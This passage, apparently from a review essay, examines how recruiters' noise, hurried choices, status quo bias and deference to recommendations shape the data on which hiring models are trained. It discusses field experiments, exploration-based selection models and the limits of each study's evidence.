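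In both countries, graders who said they trusted their feelings gave higher marks, as did those who said they always look for the best option rather than settling for a good enough one. In the Indian study, stronger supporters of women's rights gave lower marks. These differences have nothing to do with the applicants' merits. But the researchers assigned interviews at random, so a generous grader was no more likely to get one applicant than another, and over enough interviews the differences in generosity are just noise.

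The Indian study also found a strong interaction between a grader's cultural elitism and the applicant's sex, which did not appear in the US study. This pattern is more worrying because random assignment doesn't remove it. If elitist graders favor one sex and no other graders favor the other sex equally, the average mark will favor the first, and a model can learn the difference.

Noise in marks is also less useful than noise in choosing whom to interview. An inconsistent recruiter may give an unlikely applicant an interview, which can let the employer learn how that person performs, but an inconsistent grader only makes the label less reliable. Averaging several marks therefore makes sense, and Aspiring Minds used at least three raters per video for its original training data. It also dropped raters whose marks differed too much from the others'. Both steps reduce noise, but neither removes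 a bias that most of the raters share, and the second could remove the few raters who don't share it.

Teodorescu and colleagues also conclude that the company's software corrects several human biases, but their evidence for this is weak, and the study better supports the claim that graders differ. They subtracted each human mark from the software's score and found that traits associated with higher human marks were associated with a smaller difference. That is almost bound to happen, because the software's score for an interview doesn't depend on who else grades it, so a higher human mark makes the difference smaller. The study also had no data on how the applicants later performed at work, many of the Indian participants failed attention checks, and two of the five authors work for the company.

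Biased marking can also undo the benefit of noisy selection. Cowgill extends the model to interviewers who credit the better applicants, those from small firms, with only a fraction 1 − δ of their successes. The small-firm score then becomes q·p1·(1 − δ). At q = 0.40, the hiring model goes back to picking large-firm applicants once interviewers overlook more than one in ten small-firm successes. Even if the recruiter chose at random, the hiring model would go back to picking large-firm applicants once interviewers overlooked more than four in ten, and adding more noise to selection could not prevent this.

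### The experiment with software engineers

The best direct evidence comes from a field experiment at a large multinational company, reported in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020). The company was hiring software engineers at one of its locations and had trained a model on four years of applications, using applicants' education, work experience, skills and the words in their résumés. As in Cowgill's theory, applicants who had received an offer were labeled successes and all others failures. The model had no information that the company's recruiters lacked.

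About 40,000 people applied during the experiment. The model estimated that roughly 800 of them had at least a 10% chance of an offer, and the company guaranteed interviews to a randomly chosen half of these. The other half went through the usual screening by recruiters. Neither the applicants nor the interviewers knew about the experiment, so the interviewers couldn't favor or penalize the model's choices.

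About half of the model's picks would have got an interview anyway. Guaranteeing them one raised the share interviewed by 30 percentage points. Most of the remaining candidates had withdrawn, usually because they had taken another job. The extra interviews therefore went to people the model had approved but recruiters would have rejected, most often because they considered them unqualified. The pass rate for this group was 37%, calculated by dividing the extra offers by the extra interviews.

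These applicants were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and receive an offer than applicants approved by both the model and the recruiters, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured mainly by the lines of code they added and deleted. Interviewers rated the model's picks about the same as the recruiters' picks for general aptitude, but higher for leadership and cultural fit, qualities people often assume only a human can judge.

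The gains came from applicants with unconventional backgrounds, including graduates of less prestigious colleges and people without a referral, earlier work experience or time at a competitor. The company also hired more women and members of racial minorities. Cowgill reports that the effects were strongest for applicants whom recruiters had seldom chosen but had judged inconsistently, as the theory predicts. However, the section on the role of noise is blank in the March 2020 draft, and some of the draft's comparisons still contain placeholders instead of numbers. The experiment is good evidence that a model trained on biased decisions can choose better than the recruiters who made them, but much weaker evidence that the recruiters' inconsistency was the reason.

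The experiment also covered only one company filling one kind of job. The company would hire anyone who passed its interviews, so its applicants, unlike those at many employers, weren't competing for a fixed number of places. The main measure of success was also closely related to the label, because the model learned to predict which applicants the company's interviewers would approve, and the experiment then tested whether interviewers approved them. Even interviewers who didn't know about the experiment could see and hear the applicants, so any bias they shared with earlier interviewers would count in the model's favor. The data on code partly address this problem, although a good programmer may solve a task in fewer lines.

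We also don't know how far the result applies to other biases. Cowgill suggests that recruiters may be inconsistent enough about grades or college subjects for a model to learn from their exceptions, but too consistent about race or sex. Before training a model, an employer could give the same applications to several recruiters and measure how often they disagree, which Kahneman and co-authors call a noise audit. The employer would still need data on outcomes to know whether there is enough disagreement for a model to correct the bias.

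A successful model may also reduce the variation in recruiters' decisions that it learns from. When recruiters in the experiment judged the model's picks without knowing what it had recommended, they agreed with it about 60% of the time, excluding applicants who had withdrawn. When they knew, they agreed 85% of the time. If the company trained its next model on decisions made with that knowledge, the model would have fewer disagreements to learn from, and the company might have to create some deliberately.

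## How hurried decisions leave more bias in the data

A recruiter's decision can also depend on how quickly they make it. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) argue that people who choose quickly show biases they would not endorse on reflection, so a model trained on quick choices inherits more bias than one trained on slow choices. They tested this on people choosing films and on Facebook's rankings. Neither test involved hiring, but a large study of a Swiss recruitment platform found a similar pattern among recruiters.

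### A bias term for fast and slow choices

Agan and colleagues treat what a person would choose slowly as that person's preference, while accepting that nobody can observe a true preference. The bias they study is the tendency to favor people of one's own group. In their model, a person decides whether to pick an item, such as a film or a job application, and the probability of picking it is

Pr(pick) = e^v / (1 + e^v), where v = u(1 − b·g)

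Here u is how much the person would value the item on reflection, and g is 1 if the item comes from someone outside their group and 0 otherwise. The bias b is b₁ in fast settings and b₀ in slow ones, with b₁ > b₀ ≥ 0, so slow choices can also be biased, but less than fast ones.

Suppose u is 2, b₀ is 0.1 and b₁ is 0.4. The person picks an own-group item 88% of the time. They pick an equally good out-group item 86% of the time when choosing slowly and 77% of the time when choosing fast. A model that learns from the fast choices will score the out-group item lower, because its data include what people picked but not u.

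The formula gives the wrong result when u is negative, which it must be for any own-group item that people pick less than half the time. Multiplying a negative number by 0.6 moves it closer to zero, so the bias would make people pick out-group items more often. Subtracting a penalty from u would avoid this and leave the argument unchanged.

The model also pools choices from many people, so a few biased people can affect the ranking that everyone sees. In hiring, a careful recruiter could get a list shaped partly by a colleague's hurried decisions.

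### Choosing films against the clock

In the first experiment, 981 people in the United States each chose four films from a list of 42, knowing they would get a link to watch one of their choices. Each film came with a real review and the name of a stranger who supposedly recommended it. The researchers assigned the names at random, so the films recommended by one group were no better on average than those recommended by another. A film counted as own-group if the recommender's name suggested the participant's own race or sex.

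About half the participants had 15 minutes and were told that this was plenty. The rest had five minutes, were warned that this was not much time, and saw a clock counting down in milliseconds. One of them compared the stress to playing a video game.

The second experiment repeated this with 753 white men, to make the groups easier to define. Anyone who shared their race or sex counted as in-group, so the out-group consisted only of women with Black or Hispanic names.

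For each experiment, Agan and colleagues trained one model on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones. The features included the film's rating, whether it belonged to the participant's favorite genre, and the race and sex of both the participant and the recommender. Both models then ranked films for the same participants, whose choices were in neither model's training data.

| Experiment | Setting | People's preference for own-group films | Model's advantage for own-group films |
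|---|---|---|---|
| First | Unhurried | 1.4 percentage points | 1.0 places |
| First | Rushed | 3.1 percentage points | 2.7 places |
| Second | Unhurried | 0.8 points (not significant) | 1.9 places |
| Second | Rushed | 0.5 points (not significant) | 3.3 places |

The first experiment supports the theory at both steps. Hurry made people favor their own group more, and the model trained on their choices did the same. (The paper's regression gives slightly different preferences, 0.9 and 3.0 points, but the increase under time pressure is statistically significant.)

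The second experiment supports only the claim about models. The men's preference was, if anything, smaller when they were rushed, but the model trained on rushed decisions was the more biased of the two.

### Why the model's bias can be easier to see

Agan and colleagues attribute this partly to averaging. In a simulation, they gave each item a value of 0.5, plus 0.01 if it was own-group, plus an amount x that the recorded features explain and an amount z that they don't. The standard deviation was 0.01 for x and 0.05 for z. If we draw one item from each group at random, the own-group item has the higher value only about 55% of the time, because differences in z are usually much larger than the 0.01 advantage.

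A model can't predict z, so its scores leave z out. If it has learned everything else correctly, the own-group item gets the higher score about 76% of the time. The average gap is still 0.01, but the scores vary much less, which also makes the gap easier to detect statistically. In simulated samples of 500 items, the average p-value (the probability of a gap at least that large if the groups were the same) was 0.122 for the original values and 0.015 for the model's predictions.

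When a model ranks by its predictions, a small bias can move a candidate several places. Suppose its predictions for 42 films run evenly from 10% to 18%. Neighboring films are then about 0.2 points apart, so a penalty of half a point lowers a film by two or three places. If the predictions ran from 0% to 41%, the same penalty would be only half the gap between neighboring films. A small bias therefore does most damage when the features barely predict who is likely to succeed. If a résumé screener selects only the top few candidates for interviews, dropping a few places can mean rejection.

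However, a significant gap in a model's scores doesn't prove that the people it learned from were biased. In any sample, one group will come out slightly ahead by luck, and a model can learn that difference and apply it to every item. If the true bias in the simulation were zero, the test on the model's predictions would still find a significant gap in roughly 70% of samples of 100 items, compared with the 5% expected from a sound test. The film experiments have a similar weakness, because each trained only one model per setting. The 3.3 and 1.9 places describe two particular models and are weak evidence that hurry made the men more biased.

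The people being ranked lose places whether the model learned a real bias or an accident of the sample.

The ranking can also change what people choose next. In a third experiment, 757 white men chose films under time pressure. Some saw the list in random order, and others saw it as ranked by the rushed model from the second experiment, which placed own-group films about eight places higher. The men's preference for own-group films was again under one point and not significant with the random order, but rose to about four points with the model's order. Agan and colleagues call this a double penalty, because people overlook out-group items on top of any bias against the ones they see. But the instructions also told the second group that the list reflected what they would probably like most, so some may have been following advice.

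### The Facebook audits

Agan and colleagues looked for the same pattern in two Facebook systems. News Feed ranks friends' posts, while People You May Know suggests new friends, a choice that users in a survey of 300 said they considered more carefully. Among 662 US users, News Feed ranked posts by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher than posts by other friends that the user wanted to see just as much. People You May Know showed no detectable difference by race between suggested friends whom the user knew equally well. A similar audit of about 200 users in India compared Hindus and Muslims and found a gap of 1.11 places in News Feed but no detectable gap in friend suggestions. These results fit the theory, but the two systems differ in many other ways, and the researchers could not inspect how Facebook trained them.

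### Are recruiters in a hurry?

The best reason to expect something similar in hiring is that recruiters often decide quickly. Lerner and Bergman, in *Are recruiters better than a coin flip at judging resumes?*, describe a study in which 76 technical recruiters each judged about 30 engineers' résumés, spending a median of 31 seconds on each. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) cite this figure in *Hiring as Exploration* when they suggest that time pressure may worsen reviewers' biases.

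The recruiters' explanations are also consistent with automatic decisions. They most often said they had rejected an engineer for lacking a skill, but the strongest predictor of rejection was never having worked at a well-known technology firm. They may not have noticed what drove their decisions, or they may have preferred to give a more respectable reason.

Judgments that took longer than 45 seconds were more accurate, measured against the engineers' results in practice interviews. Nobody assigned the recruiters to read slowly, so the extra time may not have caused the improvement. The study also didn't test whether faster decisions were more biased. These recruiters were 21% more likely to want to interview Black and Hispanic engineers, which Lerner and Bergman attribute to employers' diversity policies. Hurrying might strengthen a habit like this as easily as a prejudice.

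A recruiter who spends 31 seconds on a résumé does not necessarily feel rushed. In the film experiments, someone who looked at all 42 films had about 7 seconds for each in the rushed setting and 21 seconds in the unhurried one. A résumé takes longer to read than a film recommendation, but in time per item alone, these recruiters resemble the unhurried group. The time spent on each résumé also varies between studies. In an earlier experiment by Lerner, which included engineers and hiring managers as well as recruiters, the median was 1 minute and 40 seconds.

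The second film experiment is a more serious problem for the argument. If time pressure reliably brings out bias, the rushed men should have favored their own group more, and they didn't. But the experiment was too small to settle the matter, because an increase as large as the first experiment's 2.1 points is only just within its margin of error. Agan (2025), in a trial registration also titled *Automating Automaticity*, planned a larger version with 1,600 white men, designed to detect an increase of that size. The registration contained no results when the researchers last updated it in July 2025.

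Hurry could also widen the gap between groups without making anyone more prejudiced. Axt and Lai, in *Reducing Discrimination*, point out that discrimination depends on how many errors people make as well as on how strongly those errors favor one group. Suppose a recruiter wrongly rejects ten good applicants, six from small firms and four from large ones. If hurry doubles the errors and the proportions stay the same, the numbers become twelve and eight, and the difference grows from two to four. (More erratic decisions can also help a model correct a bias, under the conditions in the previous section.)

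### A test on Swiss recruiters

Hangartner, Kopp and Siegenthaler studied recruiters on Job-Room, the recruitment platform of the Swiss public employment service. The platform recorded which jobseekers appeared in a recruiter's search results, how long the recruiter looked at each profile, and whether they clicked to contact the person. The data cover 43,352 recruiters and about 3.4 million profile views over ten months in 2017.

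The researchers compared jobseekers who appeared on the same list, adjusting for the other characteristics recruiters could see. Kopp (2024) explains in *Do Recruiters Penalize Men Who Prefer Low Hours?* that this comparison identifies the effect of a characteristic only if nothing outside the profile influenced the decision. That condition is more plausible here than in an interview.

Immigrants were on average 6.5% less likely to be contacted than Swiss jobseekers with otherwise identical profiles. Recruiters read profiles faster just before lunch and between five and six in the evening, and in those hours discrimination against immigrants and ethnic minorities was up to 20% higher, according to LSE's *Big data from online recruitment platforms show discrimination* (2021). This increase is relative, so a 20% rise would widen a 6.5% gap to 7.8%.

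This evidence is much closer to hiring than the film experiments, and the result is in the direction Agan and colleagues would predict. But recruiters at noon and in the evening may be hungry, tired or eager to leave as well as quick, and Hangartner and colleagues mention tiredness as a possible cause. The time of day wasn't randomly assigned, so recruiters may also have been filling different kinds of vacancy at those hours. The researchers didn't train a hiring model on the clicks.

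A model trained on all the clicks would learn from both hurried and unhurried decisions. If the gap were 6.5% in unhurried hours and 7.8% in hurried ones, and a fifth of the decisions came from the hurried hours, the average gap would be about 6.8%. Most of the bias the model learned would then be bias that recruiters show even when they take their time.

### Correcting for speed

Agan and colleagues propose using the difference between quick and careful choices to correct a model. An employer could ask recruiters to reread a random sample of résumés without a time limit, then train a second model to predict how the quick decisions differ from the careful ones for each kind of applicant. The employer could use those predictions to adjust everyone's scores. The sample could be fairly small, and the employer would not need to decide in advance which groups might be affected.

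When no careful judgments exist, Agan and colleagues suggest comparing two recorded behaviors, one more automatic than the other. On a platform like Job-Room, these might be opening a profile and contacting the jobseeker. The difference between them would understate the bias, because the more careful behavior is probably biased too. The employer would therefore have to estimate how much to scale the difference up. Some of the difference would also reflect what recruiters learn about an applicant by reading further.

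Discarding the fastest decisions would be easier but could distort the training data. In Lerner and Bergman's study, the median time was 25 seconds for a yes and 44 seconds for a no. The slow decisions alone would therefore include too many rejections and too few of the applicants whom recruiters had liked at once.

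## Status quo bias: preferring the kind of person already hired

Status quo bias in hiring usually means favoring the kind of person who has always done the job, such as graduates of the same few universities or people from large firms. A recruiter can have this bias even when reading every résumé slowly.

### How strong the bias is, and what resembles it

Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarized their students' choices in two equations. If a share N of people choose an option when all the options are new, then on average

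share choosing it when it is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83N

share choosing it when another option is the status quo = 0.83N

If 60% of people would pick an option from a neutral list, 67% pick it when it is labeled the status quo. For an option that only 10% would pick, the share rises to 25%, so the label has a larger effect on less popular options. A degree requirement might therefore survive in an old job description even if few managers would write it into a new one.

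One of the experiments closely resembles inheriting a predecessor's job description. Students played a water commissioner who had to divide scarce water between a town and its farmers, and they learned what the previous commissioner had done in an earlier drought. On average, they gave the town 153,000 acre-feet when the predecessor had given it 100,000, and 200,000 when the predecessor had given it 300,000. They also had figures on demand, so their allocations moved only part of the way toward the predecessor's. Afterwards, most students accepted that people behave like this but were slightly skeptical that they did so themselves.

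Recruiters can make the same hires for other reasons, such as liking people who resemble them. Li and colleagues cite a study of elite professional firms in which one recruiter said they loved anyone who played squash. If nobody else at the firm plays, that preference favors a candidate unlike the existing staff, whereas status quo bias would count against that candidate.

A recruiter may also have good evidence for preferring the familiar kind of applicant. If 200 people from large firms have done well and the company has never tried anyone from a small one, choosing another large-firm applicant is a reasonable way to avoid risk. Reliable evidence that people from small firms do equally well should end that preference, but it wouldn't necessarily end a status quo bias. The two motives look the same in the hiring record, because both appear as a yes for the large-firm applicant.

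### Lone finalists and male-dominated jobs

The best-known evidence from hiring comes from a 2016 *Harvard Business Review* article by Stefanie Johnson, David Hekman and Elsa Chan. According to Mental Floss' *The Token Woman or Minority in a Job Pool Has Zero Chance*, they asked 144 undergraduates to judge three résumés and also examined 598 finalists for jobs at a university. HR Dive reports that the odds of hiring a woman were 79.14 times greater when at least two finalists were women. For minority candidates, the odds were 193.72 times greater with two in the pool. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to status quo bias, arguing that when most finalists are white men, hiring another white man feels like the normal choice.

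Adding a second woman to the finalists would raise the odds of hiring a woman even if employers chose at random. With four finalists, the odds would go from 1:3 to 1:1, a threefold increase. The reported odds ratio of 79 is far larger, but its exact size means little. If a woman got the job in half the searches with two female finalists, a ratio of 79 implies that a lone female finalist got it about once in 80 searches. If she got it once in 20, the ratio would be 19. At four finalists per search, 598 finalists make only about 150 searches, so a handful of different decisions could have changed the ratio greatly.

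Departments also choose their own finalists, and one that is keen to hire a woman will probably shortlist more than one. Adding a second woman to a reluctant department's list might therefore improve women's chances much less than the odds suggest. The undergraduate experiment is less open to this objection because the researchers chose the résumés, but the students were not filling a real vacancy and would not have to work with the person they chose.

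Other evidence from universities is hard to reconcile with the claim that the only woman on a shortlist has almost no chance of being hired. *Women have substantial advantage in STEM faculty hiring* cites an analysis of 89 US research universities in which women made up 11% of applicants in electrical engineering but 32% of hires, and 20% of applicants in mathematics but 32% of hires. With so few women applying, many shortlists probably had only one woman, unless departments shortlisted women at a much higher rate than men. Grens's *Bias in Hiring Female STEM Faculty* describes a simulated search in which science and engineering faculty were twice as likely to choose a woman as a man, all else being equal. The finalist result may be accurate for one university, but the wider evidence doesn't support it as a general rule.

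A broader version of the idea has better support. Galos and Coppock (2023) reanalyzed earlier hiring experiments by occupation and compared the results with each occupation's share of women. Single experiments had usually been too small to settle the matter, but together they confirmed that an occupation's gender make-up predicts the gender bias in hiring for it, and employers do seem to favor the sex that already dominates a job. Status quo bias would produce this pattern, but so would stereotypes about who is good at the work. The pattern is therefore well supported, at least for sex, but there is fairly little evidence that status quo bias causes it.

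### How a model can favor a type that no recruiter prefers

If recruiters favor the familiar type, a model trained to predict their decisions can learn that preference. Some vendors go further and build their models from an employer's current staff. One that has done so is pymetrics, which tests applicants with computer games.

Supervised learning can favor the familiar type of applicant even when every recruiter is fair. Suppose a company has interviewed many applicants from large firms and reliably hires 30% of them. Applicants from small firms are better, and the company would hire 40% of them, but it has interviewed only three. The chance that it hired none of the three is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. If that happens, a model that relies on past rates scores small-firm applicants at zero. The company then interviews no more of them, so it never gets the data that would correct the mistake.

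If the company had hired all three, the model would have scored small-firm applicants much too high, but the company would then have interviewed more of them and soon learned their true rate. Underestimates therefore tend to last longer than overestimates. This most hurts the types of applicants with the fewest past interviews, because estimates from small samples are the most likely to be badly wrong.

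The usual remedy is exploration. Computer scientists call deciding when to explore a "bandit problem", after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler facing several machines has to decide when to play the one that has paid best so far and when to try the others.

### The Fortune 500 company

Li and colleagues compared the two approaches using records of 88,666 applications, from January 2016 to April 2019, to a Fortune 500 company that hires for consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company's recruiters screened applicants from a standardized online form, without meeting them, and rejected 95%. Even so, only one in ten interviews led to a hire. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants but under 5% of hires, while women made up 33% of applicants and 34% of hires.

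The researchers first built a supervised model to predict whether an applicant, if interviewed, would receive an offer and accept it. Its features included education, work experience, referrals, race and sex. They trained it on the 2,617 people the company interviewed before 2018, then applied it to the 39,947 people who applied in 2018 and 2019. Each month it selected as many people as the recruiters had. Given one interviewee who had joined the company and one who hadn't, it ranked the one who joined higher 64% of the time.

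Li and colleagues trained their model only on applicants who had been interviewed, which kept recruiters' screening decisions out of the label. The label still reflected interviewers' preferences, because interviewers decided who got an offer. The study therefore can't show how much of the model's tendency to select familiar types came from biased interviewers and how much came from a shortage of data about everyone else.

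### A bonus for uncertainty

The second model started from the same predictions but added a bonus for applicants unlike those in the training data:

score = predicted chance of a hire + 1.96 × B

B = √[(x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)]

Here x is the applicant's list of features, x̄ is the average list, and V measures how much the features varied in the training data. B is large for an applicant far from the average, especially on a feature that hardly varied among earlier interviewees. Statisticians call this method an upper confidence bound because it scores each applicant at the high end of the plausible range.

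With a single feature, the formula for B simplifies to √((1 − p)/n) for a small-firm applicant and √(p/m) for a large-firm one. Here n is the number of small-firm people the company has interviewed, m is the number from large firms, and p is the small-firm share of the total.

Suppose the company has interviewed 950 people from large firms and hired 285 (30%), and interviewed 50 from small firms and hired five (10%). A supervised model would score the two groups at 0.30 and 0.10 and select only large-firm applicants. The bonus is 1.96 × √(0.95/50) = 0.27 for small firms and 0.01 for large ones, which raises the scores to 0.37 for small-firm applicants and 0.31 for large-firm applicants. The company therefore gives its next 30 interviews to small-firm applicants and then retrains the model. The table shows what happens if those interviews go badly (three hires) or well (12 hires).

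| Small-firm record | Predicted chance | Bonus | Small-firm score | Large-firm score | Next interviews go to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hires from 50 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.31 | Small firm |
| 8 hires from 80 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.32 | Large firm |
| 17 hires from 80 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.32 | Small firm |

If the interviews go badly, large-firm applicants rank first again, and the company will have made about three hires instead of the expected nine. If they go well, small-firm applicants keep getting interviews. At a steady hiring rate of 40%, their predicted chance would pass 0.30 after roughly 100 extra interviews, and they would then rank first without any bonus.

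The 0.27 bonus in the example is more than three times the usual 95% margin of error for five hires out of 50, which is about 0.08. The formula accounts for how unusual an applicant is but not for how much outcomes vary, so the model explores more than a standard confidence interval would justify. An employer could reduce exploration by choosing a multiplier smaller than 1.96.

### Who got the interviews

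The published version of the study gives these results for the two models and the company's own recruiters. The models' hiring rates are estimates.

| | Recruiters | Supervised model | Exploration model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and Hispanic share of people selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of people selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Share of people selected whom the company hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |

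Both models chose people the company was far more likely to hire. The supervised model cut the Black and Hispanic share of those chosen by more than half, while the exploration model more than doubled it. Li and colleagues conclude that the recruiters were not trading quality for diversity, since the company could have had more of both.

The hiring rate was five percentage points lower with exploration than under the supervised model. The gap seems to have closed by the end of the 16 months, although the estimates are too noisy to be sure.

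The result for women counts against the idea that supervised models always favor the majority. Women were a minority of applicants, but they made up about a third of the people interviewed, so both models had plenty of data on them.

Black and Hispanic applicants received only slightly larger bonuses than others on average. The bonus depends on every feature, so a white applicant with an unusual career could get a large one too. But when a company selects only about one applicant in 20, a slight advantage can change whom it picks.

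### Estimating outcomes for people nobody interviewed

The models often chose applicants whom recruiters had rejected, and nobody knows whether the company would have hired them. Li and colleagues dealt with this selective-labels problem in three ways.

The researchers also trained a model to predict recruiters' choices and compared it with the supervised model on people the company had interviewed. Where the two models disagreed, the company had hired 17–20% of the applicants the supervised model preferred and 5–8% of those preferred by the model of recruiters' choices. However, recruiters may be most useful for rejecting hopeless applicants, whom this comparison leaves out.

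The researchers therefore also reweighted the interviewees to represent everyone the models would have chosen. If recruiters interviewed one in 20 applicants with a certain record, and a model would have selected all 20, each interviewee with that record counts as 20 people. The 32% and 27% in the table come from this method. It works only if the interviewees were no better than the rejected applicants with the same record. That is plausible here because recruiters saw little that the data left out. They did see the name of each college, while the models had only broader facts, such as whether it was highly ranked.

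To test this assumption, Li and colleagues relied on the company's random assignment of applicants to recruiters, some of whom were much more lenient than others. If recruiters could spot hidden quality, the few people whom strict recruiters let through should have done better in interviews, but they didn't. The researchers also looked at applicants who got an interview only because they were assigned a lenient recruiter. Within this group, applicants with high exploration scores and those with high supervised scores were both more likely to get hired, but those with high exploration scores were more likely to be Black or Hispanic, while those with high supervised scores were less likely to be.

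Because these three methods have different weaknesses but lead to the same conclusion, the evidence is fairly convincing that the models chose better than the recruiters, at least by the company's own standard.

### Objections to the exploration result

The company never used either model, so Li and colleagues could retrain each one only on applicants whom it selected and recruiters had also interviewed. In their example, the exploration model selects 50 theater majors but recruiters interviewed only five, so the model learns only from those five. Its uncertainty and the bonus for the next theater major therefore stay high. In real use the bonus would shrink faster, and the 24.3% might not last. The Black and Hispanic share showed no downward trend over the 16 months, which could mean that these applicants did well or that the model learned slowly.

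Another objection is that getting hired doesn't mean doing the job well. Only 296 people in the training data had performance ratings. Among them, people with higher exploration scores tended to have better ratings, though the relationship wasn't always statistically significant. The people recruiters were most likely to pick did no better and perhaps worse. This evidence is weak, but it doesn't suggest that recruiters were giving up easy hires to find better workers.

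Using race and sex as features could also cause legal trouble. When Li and colleagues removed them, the exploration model's Black and Hispanic share fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' 10%. The Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. Most applicants were Asian, so being Asian had made a person look typical. Without that information, the model gave many Asian applicants larger exploration bonuses for their less common education and work histories.

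The researchers also tested a quota by forcing the supervised model's selections to match the mix of applicants, and the estimated hiring rate fell to about 10%. They attribute the drop to timing. The quota required about one Black or Hispanic applicant from each batch of 100, however strong the batch was, while the exploration model could take several from one batch and none from the next.

Exploration also doesn't guarantee any group a share of interviews. In one simulation, Li and colleagues gradually raised the quality of Black applicants until the company would have hired all of them. The exploration model began selecting more of them much sooner than the supervised model, which was slow to pick up the change because it rarely selected them. When they instead lowered the quality of minority applicants, the exploration model cut their interviews drastically.

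The benefits might also shrink if many employers explored too. One company that explores can find good people its competitors overlook, but if all of them explore, they will compete for the same people. The study covers only one company, so it can't test this.

### When the recommendation becomes the default

A model rarely makes the final choice, and employers often rely on a recruiter to catch its mistakes. But when a recruiter opens a list of recommended applicants, the default is to accept it. In Cowgill's experiment, recruiters agreed with the model far more often when they knew what it had recommended.

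Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people also follow racially biased recommendations. They asked 528 people online to choose candidates for 16 occupations, ranging from construction manager to housekeeper. Each participant had four minutes to pick three of five candidates for interview. Two of the five were white men, two were equally qualified men from one other racial group, and the fifth lacked the qualifications. The researchers simulated the recommendations, basing the moderate levels of bias on tests of real language models.

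Without recommendations, participants showed no significant racial preference. When the simulated system recommended both white candidates and neither non-white candidate for a high-status job, participants picked more white than non-white candidates 90% of the time. When it recommended only the non-white candidates, participants favored non-white candidates about as often. For low-status jobs, participants followed severely biased recommendations about 85% of the time. When moderately biased recommendations favored white candidates for high-status jobs 74% of the time, participants favored them 75% of the time.

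The white share of interviews rose from about 50% to 63%, a large shift from a single recommendation. The 90% figure isn't the favored group's share of interviews, since anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick two people from one group and one from the other.

The candidates were also equally good, so following the recommendation didn't mean choosing a worse one. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found that the status quo has less effect on people with a strong preference, so a recruiter with one outstanding applicant might ignore the advice more often. Most of Wilson and colleagues' participants had little or no hiring experience, but more experience made no detectable difference. People who rated the recommendations as poor or unimportant still shifted towards them in some conditions. Participants may have accepted the advice as a default or assumed that the system had information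 they lacked, but the experiment didn't test why they followed it.

Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, found that advice can also reduce bias. Each participant read eight real professional biographies, split evenly between two similar occupations, such as surgeon and physician, and picked the four that belonged to a given one. Some had help from a neural network and others from a simpler model based on which words a biography contained. The researchers measured bias as the share of women whom participants identified correctly minus the share of men. In the table, positive numbers favor women, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant gap.

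| Occupation | People alone | With the neural network | With the word-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegal | +0.09* | +0.03 | +0.15* |
| Teacher | +0.10* | +0.02 | +0.07 |
| Surgeon | −0.06 | −0.03 | −0.16* |

With the neural network's help, participants showed no significant bias in any of the six occupations tested. The word-based model made their bias worse for paralegals and surgeons, but helped them identify more people correctly. Peng and colleagues describe the neural network as unbiased, but their figures show significant gaps for three occupations when it worked alone. So a somewhat biased model can still reduce the bias of the people it advises.

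The explanation seems to be how often people deferred to each model. When the word-based model was wrong, participants followed it 70–81% of the time, compared with 50–66% for the neural network. Peng and colleagues suggest that people found the word-based model easier to understand, but this is a guess, since participants saw only its recommendations, on the same screen as everyone else. Random recommendations also removed the significant gaps for paralegals and teachers, which suggests that the neural network may be only partly responsible for removing them.

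The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Peng and colleagues' biographies contained clues to a right answer, which gave people a reason to reject bad advice. Wilson and colleagues' candidates were equally good, so a biased recommendation could determine whom people chose. Real shortlists are probably often closer to Wilson and colleagues' experiment, because earlier screening has already removed the weakest applicants.

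### From recommendation to hiring record

When recruiters act on a model's recommendation, their decision enters the hiring record and may help train the next model. Suppose applicants from small firms deserve half of a company's interviews, but recruiters give them 40% and give the rest to applicants from large firms. A model that learns from those decisions and always selects the type recruiters chose more often will recommend only applicants from large firms. If recruiters accept its advice half the time and otherwise choose as before, the share of interviews going to applicants from small firms falls to 20%.

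Retraining the model doesn't necessarily lower the small-firm share further. The model will again recommend only large-firm applicants, but if recruiters still choose small-firm applicants 40% of the time when they decide for themselves, the share stays at 20%. It keeps falling only if the recruiters' own choices change too. If status quo bias leads them to treat the latest intake as the normal kind of hire, their own rate drops to 20%, and the small-firm share falls to 10% in the next round and 5% in the one after.

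There is good evidence that people follow recommendations and that supervised models favor types of candidates with a track record. It is plausible that these effects reinforce each other, but none of these studies observed this in a real hiring model retrained several times on decisions it had influenced.

The same process can also favor a neglected type of candidate. Li and colleagues cite research in which temporary affirmative action led to lasting gains in minority representation. Employers may have learned that the new hires were good at the work, or may just have gotten used to hiring people like them. Either way, the hiring records available to train a later model would include more such people.

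An employer can keep some of its data free of the model's influence by hiding the recommendations for a random sample of applications and marking those decisions. Comparing them with the other decisions would show how much recruiters defer to the model, and developers could give the independent decisions more weight when they train the next model. But these decisions would still reflect the recruiters' own preference for the familiar type, so the employer would also need exploration.

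## Recency bias and the order in which candidates are seen

In hiring, "recency bias" can mean three things. A recruiter may give too much weight to the last candidate or impression, or to the latest job on a résumé. A developer may also train a model mostly on the latest records, which is a choice about data, not a recruiter's error of judgment. There is strong evidence that interview order affects people's decisions, but no study appears to have shown that a hiring model inherited recency bias from those decisions.

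### How one candidate affects the next

*Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments* (Radbruch and Schiprowski, 2024) studies two selection processes in which the order of interviews was close to random. The first, with 29,466 interviews, was for a German study grant. Each interviewer saw 12 candidates over two days and rated them from 1 to 10, with 8 or more counting as a yes. The second, with 8,423 interviews, was hiring at a large consulting company, where an interviewer typically saw three candidates a day. Neither process had a daily quota, so one candidate's success didn't take a place from another.

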